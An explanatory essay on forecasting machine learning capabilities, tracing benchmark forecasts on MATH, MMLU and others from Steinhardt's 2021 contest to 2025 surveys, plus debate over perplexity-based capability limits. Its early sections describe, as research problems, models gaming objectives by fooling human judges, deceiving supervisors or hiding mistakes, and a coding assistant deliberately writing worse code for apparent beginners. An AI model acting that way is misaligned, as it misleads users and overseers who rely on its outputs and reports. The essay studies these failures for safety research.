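# Forecasting machine learning capabilities and benchmark progress as an AI safety problem

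## Why does AI safety need forecasts of what machine learning systems will do?

Capability forecasting means making quantitative predictions about what machine learning systems will be able to do and how they will fail. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out the behaviour they want line by line, and they find out much of what a system can do by testing it afterwards. Preparing for a dangerous ability takes longer, because people have to build tests for it and protections against it, and governments may need years to pass a law. A forecast lets that work start before the ability exists.

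Forecasters of machine learning may predict a test score, a dangerous ability or failure, such as a model deceiving its supervisors, or an effect in the world, such as a wave of cyberattacks. Success with one kind of forecast does not automatically carry over to the others. A forecaster could predict next year's mathematics scores exactly and still have no idea whether the models that earn them will hide mistakes from their users.

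### Benchmarks, probabilities and scoring

Most of the numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH, for example, is a dataset of high school competition mathematics problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021. A model's score is the percentage of problems it answers correctly. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score that anyone has credibly reported for an eligible system by a given date.

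A forecast distribution shows how sure a forecaster is about next year's state-of-the-art score, which a single number can't do. It gives a probability to every possible outcome, and percentiles summarise it. If her 90th percentile is 70 points, she sees a 90% chance that the score will be at or below 70 and a 10% chance that it will be higher. For safety planning, the upper percentiles can matter more than the median (the 50th percentile), because they describe how good the systems might be if progress is fast.

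A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. But forecasts can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

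Proper scoring rules deal with this. Under such a rule a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she really believes. One of them, the Brier score, is a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a test by June:

- If she reports 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
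- If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.
- If she hedges and reports 50%, she also expects 0.25.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², so misreporting adds (*p* − *q*)² to her expected penalty. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the rule would reward her for overstating her confidence.

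### The 2021 call for measurements

In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for up to $1 million each, over up to two years, to work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* listed four research directions. The first was about how risks change as systems improve, including risks that might appear suddenly and worldwide with little time to react. Jacob Steinhardt's *Measuring and forecasting risks* describes this direction in detail.

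Steinhardt defined a measurement as any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, associated with a phenomenon of interest. The definition includes accuracy on a benchmark, a curve of accuracy against model size, and a set of a few hundred common misconceptions used to check whether a model repeats human falsehoods. It excludes single anecdotes, thought experiments, theorems, and methods for improving performance. Steinhardt complained that nobody had yet found a way to measure many of the most important risks.

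The call named failures that could get worse as capabilities improve, unlike ordinary errors, which better systems make less often.

*Objective hacking* happens when a model finds outputs that score well on the explicit objective but that nobody intended or wanted. It can occur even when human judges supply the objective, in which case training rewards fooling the judges. Steinhardt suggested studying this with supervisors of different quality. Rushed crowd workers would supervise a model, and a more careful person would look for the bad outputs they let through. Researchers would then repeat this with stronger models. The aim is to learn how much more attention each gain in capability demands, and whether a slightly more attentive supervisor could steer a much more powerful model.

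*Competent misgeneralization* occurs when a system in situations unlike those in training keeps its abilities but pursues an undesirable objective. This is more worrying than a system that merely breaks down. On the robustness benchmarks of the time, larger models generally did better under unfamiliar conditions. Steinhardt doubted that this trend would last, partly because the models' training data might already cover the supposedly unfamiliar conditions, and partly because larger models did worse on some tests. Most of those benchmarks also tested individual classifications, while the largest risks come from failures of complex, coherent courses of action.

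*Intent misalignment* is the gap between what a model can do and what it does when a user asks. For example, a coding assistant might write correct code when the prompt contains professional-quality code, but buggy code when the same request appears to come from a beginner. The model can understand the request and write correct code, so the bugs are not due to a lack of ability. If performance improved only because the instructions became clearer, that would not be evidence of misalignment. Steinhardt called distinguishing between these cases one of the core research challenges.

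Steinhardt also worried about abilities that nobody had thought to look for, and pointed to results from the language model GPT-3 in which abilities improved unevenly with scale. A fourfold increase in model size raised a translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on a test of physical common sense only from 65% to 85%. If an important ability can arrive as quickly as the translation skill did, tracking visible abilities over time gives too little warning. The call therefore sought *precursors*, earlier signs that an ability is on its way. Steinhardt asked, for example, whether anyone could have predicted from GPT-1 that GPT-2 would perform tasks without being shown examples.

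To judge how far a proposal looked ahead, Steinhardt gave a ladder of knowledge, each rung of which tells a forecaster more:

1. Find any example of the phenomenon.
2. Investigate and characterise it systematically.
3. Understand when it tends to increase or decrease as developers add resources such as data and model size.
4. Describe its scaling behaviour quantitatively.

For objective hacking, the first rung might be one observed case of a model gaming its score, and the fourth might be a curve relating the rate of gaming to model size. A forecaster needs the fourth rung to predict how much the rate will change, because the third shows only the direction.

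Despite its title, the published text is a request for measurements that would make forecasts possible, not for a forecasting contest. Steinhardt separately commissioned a contest from the forecasting company Hypermind.

One objection is that the worst failures can't be measured until they happen, because they break with the trend. Steinhardt replied that researchers can produce milder versions now, as with the rushed crowd workers, and that measuring is different from extrapolating a trend. Sometimes a measurement shows that a reassuring trend is unreliable. His reply seems right, but it leaves open whether mild failures scale like severe ones, and methods for predicting failures are still much less developed than methods for predicting scores.

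### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their many examples, models scored near zero on multi-digit arithmetic across a wide range of sizes, then improved sharply at larger sizes.

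Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of scoring rule produces many of these jumps. If a problem has five steps and a model earns credit only for getting all of them right, a model with a 50% chance of success at each step solves 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of such problems. At 80% per step it solves about 33%, and at 90% about 59%. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% therefore adds 26 points to the score without any abrupt change inside the model. The effect is stronger with ten steps, where the 50% model solves about one problem in a thousand and would most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, much of the suddenness went away.

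This reply helps forecasters but is less reassuring about the risk, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes four of the five steps of a break-in has not broken in, so the practical ability can still arrive quickly even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The smooth curve does offer a precursor of the kind Steinhardt wanted, but to use it, a forecaster has to know in advance which steps matter and how to score them. Real steps are also rarely independent, since a model may notice an early mistake and fix it.

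Later research complicated both positions by showing that scores on multiple-choice tests can be hard to predict even when the probability a model gives to the right answer rises smoothly. That probability may rise from 20% to 30%, but the model will still get the question wrong if a wrong answer has risen to 35%. Forecasters must therefore also predict how probability moves among the wrong answers. In one study, researchers used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight standard tasks. Their predictions were within two points on four tasks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four.

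In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted models' abilities against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than against model size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. So the choice of scoring rule explains many of the jumps in ability, but probably not all of them.

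### Capability limits and the problem of where to put them

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

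OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better for both. The penalty −log *p* is a proper scoring rule, so the proposal would grade AI systems as forecasters of text.

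Pachocki also linked abilities to loss values. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The mathematics was observed after the fact. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast, but a vague one, because it does not specify the capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked on seeing the graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on it.

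Pretraining loss itself has also surprised people. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that new laws in several jurisdictions largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that pretraining might be reaching its limits. For a while OpenAI's figures were consistent with such a limit. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Loss then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted a decline of about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects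 that some of the acceleration may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it has little test data. But a regulator who had planned around the old rate would have had very little time to react.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and several objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he found it inadequate as the basis for a limit because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A cap on loss would have treated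 the two models the same. Kaplan also feared that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that labs could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project shared several of these worries but still backed the idea. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that labs could game the measure, and gives a deliberately silly example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues worried more that labs would store up unused improvements in training methods, which would allow them to catch up rapidly once a limit was loosened or broken. Pachocki had conceded that loss is detached from evaluations anyone can act on. This did not much trouble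 Larsen and colleagues, who think AI development should slow down now, whatever the next model can do. Anyone who agrees can set a limit at today's level without a forecast. But Altman and Brockman want limits that loosen in stages, and choosing each new limit requires predicting what a model just short of it could do.

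## What did Steinhardt's contest ask, and how wrong were the forecasters?

Steinhardt's contest asked forecasters to predict the best score that anyone would report on each of four existing benchmarks, with the first deadline less than a year away. This is one of the easiest kinds of capability forecast, because the contestants did not have to predict deception, cyberattacks or an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

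Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned six questions from Hypermind, which pays people for accurate forecasts. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, and Steinhardt later said that Open Philanthropy had funded the work. As *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on the blog Bounded Regret, explains, two questions were about geopolitics and four about capabilities. The geopolitical questions concerned the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The other four covered these benchmarks:

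- MATH, the competition mathematics problems.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from high school to professional level.
- Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what is happening in short videos.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can still classify small images after an attacker has subtly altered them to cause mistakes. It measures robustness, which Steinhardt counted as a safety property.

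For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the state of the art on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and entries closed at the end of September 2021.

Under the contest's rules, a model tested on MATH could write out its working, and its developers could train it on anything except the test problems. The model did not have to be public, but for a score to count, the developers had to report it in a paper or an official announcement. Forecasters were therefore predicting what labs would publish by each date, which can lag behind what their models can do.

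MATH looked very hard at the time. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best language model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 6.9%. A version with 0.1 billion got 5.4%, so each tenfold increase in size added only about 1.3 points. At that rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. Models also did worse if they wrote out a solution before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues, who included Steinhardt, concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

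Hypermind's forecasters expected faster progress on MATH than Steinhardt did. Their central forecasts were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected the dataset to stay hard for some time, and he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. "This still just seems wild to me," he wrote in August 2021, though he assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong.

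### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of four independent outcomes about 5% of the time. But these outcomes weren't independent, since better language models raise both scores, so the number of misses alone is weak evidence of bad calibration. The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20%.

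The MMLU forecast failed more gradually. DeepMind's Gopher passed the forecast in December 2021, a few months after entries closed, scoring 60.0%, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% the following March.

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties were improving slowly. But it is weak evidence for a general claim, since the shortfall was under four points on one benchmark and within the range that forecasters had considered possible. Because of this shortfall, forecasters could not have fixed their errors simply by raising every prediction.

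### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained Google's general-purpose model PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific preprints and web pages containing mathematics. Web scrapers often strip out formulas, so the team processed these pages in a way that kept the formulas.

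Minerva then wrote 64 step-by-step solutions to each problem and submitted the most common final answer. Majority voting works because a model can make many different mistakes, so its wrong answers rarely match.

PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH. The extra training raised the score to 33.6% with one solution per problem, and voting raised it to 50.3%. None of this improvement required a larger model, so the 10³⁵ extrapolation did not apply to it. The extrapolation correctly implied that size alone would not be enough, but it could not be used to predict how quickly other methods would help. Prompting a model to reason step by step and voting among its answers became popular only in 2022. A careful forecaster who read the MATH paper in 2021 would have learned that writing out solutions made models worse.

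### Was the contest at fault?

Google released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The published record before Minerva was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the official result would have been below the forecast of 12.7%.

The announcement date explains why the error was so large in the first year, but not why the forecasters underestimated progress. A later announcement would have moved the large miss to 2023, for which the contestants had predicted 21%. The ability also existed before the announcement. OpenAI's davinci-002 was already public, and it scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, but nobody had published a comparable result for it.

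Steinhardt considered other possible explanations for the errors. The prizes were small. The average contestant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each date. Hypermind's interface also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions, which may have made the intervals too narrow. The contestants may also have lacked the right skills, since forecasting contests are usually about geopolitics.

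Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's analysis of perplexity limits, published his entries. He had an excellent record elsewhere, including first place on the leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER, but his MATH forecast was even further off than the Hypermind aggregate. He hadn't used the maximum spread that the interface allowed, and he thought it about 90% likely that the actual result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. The interface's limit on spread mattered more for his MMLU forecast, where he gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result without that limit.

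Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. He paid a high hourly rate, and the group used software that let it enter any distribution. Samotsvety saw only about a one in four chance that models would score above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, four years later. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so these may not be fully independent checks, but poor pay and a bad interface can't explain the Samotsvety forecast.

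But the forecasters could have made better use of the history of earlier benchmarks. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that forecasters should spread their probabilities widely when a benchmark is new, scores are low, and few people have tried to improve them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Evans thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted that this was hindsight. Lifland agreed that he had given too little weight to such cases. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models.

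Steinhardt argued that the contestants could not have been missing any obvious expertise, because they had done better than he had, and he believed he expected faster progress than most machine learning researchers. This is plausible but hard to check, since those researchers hadn't registered predictions. He said at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He later wrote less generously that the contestants seemed not to be very good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough.

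### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023, which came out of a one-hour meeting with his research group. He wrote down his reasoning, so he could later check it as well as the forecasts.

For MATH, he started by listing ways to improve on Minerva:

- *A better method than majority vote*: easily 8 points, and up to 25. The middle-sized Minerva model produced a correct solution somewhere among its 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked out the right answer on only 43%.
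- *More training on mathematics*: about 5 points.
- *Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning*: 3 to 5 points, and possibly 10.
- *A better-trained base model*: about 4 points. PaLM had learned from too little text for its size.
- *A larger model*: perhaps 2 points.

He did not expect all of these to happen. If at least one large organisation tried to improve the score, his median forecast was a gain of 21 points, to about 71%. His 25th percentile was a gain of 14 points and his 80th percentile was a gain of 28.

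He then extrapolated the trend. By his estimate the record had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big jump, so he guessed that the record would rise at 60% of that rate. This gave 50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9, or about 71%, the same as his first estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had no precise basis for the 60%.

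Steinhardt estimated a 12% chance that nobody would make a major advance in a given year. He counted six leading language model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically about mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6%. He doubled this because a quiet year for one kind of paper is probably a quiet year for the other, and because a new language model might not use Minerva's methods.

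He combined all this into a median forecast of 71%. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a median of 74%, so he moved his own up to 73%. His final 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th was 90%, a very wide range for a forecast one year ahead.

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on past trends, because progress there had been steadier. Minerva beat Chinchilla by 20.1 points on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A model that combined their strengths would therefore score about 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall, or 74.2%. He added a year of slightly slowed progress, which brought the estimate to 85%, then allowed for the chance that no important new model would appear and settled on a median of 82%.

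### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

On 30 June 2023, the MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The MMLU record, set by GPT-4, was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

The MATH score came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. The paper also reported a higher score, 78.2%. To get it, they used labels from human reviewers to train a second model to judge each step of a solution, then submitted the solution this model rated highest. But their training data included 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems. They tested only on the remaining 500, which kept the comparison fair for their own purposes, but training on test problems broke the forecasting question's rule. Even 78.2% would have fallen between Steinhardt's median and his 80th percentile.

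The small test also makes the comparison with his median less precise. A score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, so the gap between 69.6% and 73% could be partly due to chance.

Soon after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's blog disagreed about whether that should count. Some pointed out that the original competitions ban calculators, and that a program can solve some of the problems by trying every possible answer. The state of the art in the summer of 2023 was therefore 70%, 78% or 84%, depending on the rules, and that range is as large as the progress forecast for a whole year.

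Steinhardt judged his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained GPT-4, so he could only guess that the model's larger size had contributed about 5 points, a better balance between size and training text about 4, and fine-tuning another 8. In the fine-tuning, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on correct step-by-step solutions that the model itself had written. OpenAI had done this only to make the format consistent, but similar training had raised scores elsewhere.

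He had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more text as well, which he thought was worth 2 points. He had also forgotten that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's extra mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva. He rated himself higher on MMLU because he had correctly expected general scaling to be the main source of progress. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to help, but GPT-4 set its record without it.

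Metaculus users did slightly better than Steinhardt, by his account, because they expected a little more progress and his larger error was on MMLU. The two forecasts were similar partly because he had adjusted his towards theirs.

Hypermind's contestants did worst overall, even though their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, a month after Steinhardt's. In July their medians had been 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. They did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned publicly that 72.5% looked too low, since combining the strengths of two existing models would beat it. One contestant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores led poorly informed forecasters to predict lower scores, and wondered whether some forecasts were left over from the year before.

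Two questions are too few to tell us much about who was the better forecaster. But Steinhardt, who had been surprised by a forecast of 52% for 2025, later made well-judged forecasts for the year ahead through an hour of organised discussion. It helped that Minerva had by then shown which methods worked.

### The 2021 forecasts in 2025

Metaculus ran its own versions of the contest's questions, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Both closed on 29 June 2025, but Metaculus had not resolved the MATH question by October 2025. A similar question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

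Hypermind's 2021 forecast for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. The record was at least 42 points higher than that 52%, so the forecasters missed by more than they had in 2022. Minerva had scored within two points of the 2025 forecast three years earlier.

The best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, roughly the level Planned Obsolescence gives for human experts in each subject. Participants in another 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Metaculus users came much closer. In July 2022, just after Minerva was announced, their median forecasts for June 2025 were 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU.

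## Have forecasters become more accurate since?

In the summer of Minerva's release, a much larger group also forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters (generalists with strong records on earlier questions) and 80 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other dangers. They made forecasts, argued with people who disagreed, and forecast again. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute published its first accuracy results that September.

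Both groups had expected too little progress in AI. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

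The MATH and MMLU forecasts were for 2024, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The superforecasters had trouble with MATH partly because they missed recent news. In the opening round their 95th percentile was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but not by enough. The experts' final median was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's, but he gave more probability to very high scores, which he attributed to practising calibration.

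The participants' low AI forecasts look like a mistake specific to AI, because they were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was.

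Over all 38 questions, most of them not about AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made the simple algorithms harder to beat. Assuming no change would have given very inaccurate forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

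Open Philanthropy had also paid for a set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested the forecasts for bias by checking where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, results should be spread evenly across the percentiles, and they were when all the questions were pooled. But pooling hid errors in opposite directions, because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

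Prieto was wary of concluding that AI was improving quickly on tests while the rest of the world lagged behind, partly because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. One measured the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

Metaculus users did only slightly better than chance. About 70% of their forecasts beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range, and their average score was well below the site's usual level. Unlike the miss on MATH in Steinhardt's contest, their biggest misses did not come from papers published at the last minute.

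### Benchmark scores in 2025

Forecasts of 2025 scores look much better. The website AI Digest invited people to predict the coming year, and 421 of them answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
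| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a model can score above 1 by outperforming that solution. The result covers only five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have done better on those five.

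The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because the accurate overall median depended heavily on people who had seen a jump in scores before they made their predictions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, up from a record of 2%. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), o3 had passed earlier respondents' median for the end of 2025 before that year began. Those respondents' median was therefore at least 16 points too low. Of the 413 ranked forecasters, 275 answered after the announcement, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

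When o3 was announced, FrontierMath was less than two months old and the best existing models scored close to zero on it. Owain Evans had said that forecasters should spread their probabilities widely in such situations.

Bad information also contributed to the forecasting error on Cybench. The survey gave the best existing score as 35% because Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also thought that labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

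Forecasters instead overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that labs were competing hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly towards the maximum once they start improving. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and was slightly puzzled that scores hadn't ended up nearer 90%.

AI Digest's respondents may have done better because forecasters had become more skilful, or because they were different people answering easier questions. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. A group like this could do well in a year of rapid progress just because it always expects rapid progress.

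Epoch AI partly checked this by comparing respondents who expected such machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group made higher benchmark forecasts but was no more accurate, and if anything was slightly less so. This counts against the idea that the most bullish people got lucky, though all the respondents had chosen to take a survey advertised to people already interested in AI progress.

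The one-year horizon probably helped too. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an International Math Olympiad gold by 2025. By December 2024 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. However, the Metaculus question required a public model, and only 15 people had answered it. A short horizon also can't be the whole explanation, since Steinhardt's contestants missed badly on MATH when forecasting only nine months ahead. Prieto found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate at about two years than at less than one. There is less evidence for longer horizons, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats applying these methods to long-range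 questions as an open problem.

The survey is decent evidence that an interested crowd can forecast familiar benchmarks a year ahead. It is weaker evidence that forecasters in general have improved, because the tournament's superforecasters didn't answer the same questions as a group.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection, found that most well-known public predictions about 2025 erred in the other direction, overestimating progress. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another prediction was that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, would reach 75% by the end of the year, but the best score then was about 37%.

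This contradicts the tournament results less directly than it seems to. People who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make predictions that others notice, as noted in the collection, and the median of several hundred private forecasts doesn't have this selection effect. But it does mean "people always underestimate AI" is a bad rule for correcting an individual's forecast.

### Risk levels

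The AI Digest survey also asked about danger, using the four risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each category. Respondents gave the probability that a rating would rise by the end of 2025:

- *Cybersecurity*, low to medium: 60%. It rose.
- *Model autonomy*, low to medium: 65%. It rose.
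- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk*, medium to high: 30%. It rose.
- *Persuasion*, medium to high: 40%. OpenAI dropped the category, so there was no answer.

The median respondent was on the right side of 50% for two of the three resolved questions. The average Brier score for these forecasts was about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that respondents had no skill, and events given a 30% chance should happen fairly often. Still, these forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark forecasts.

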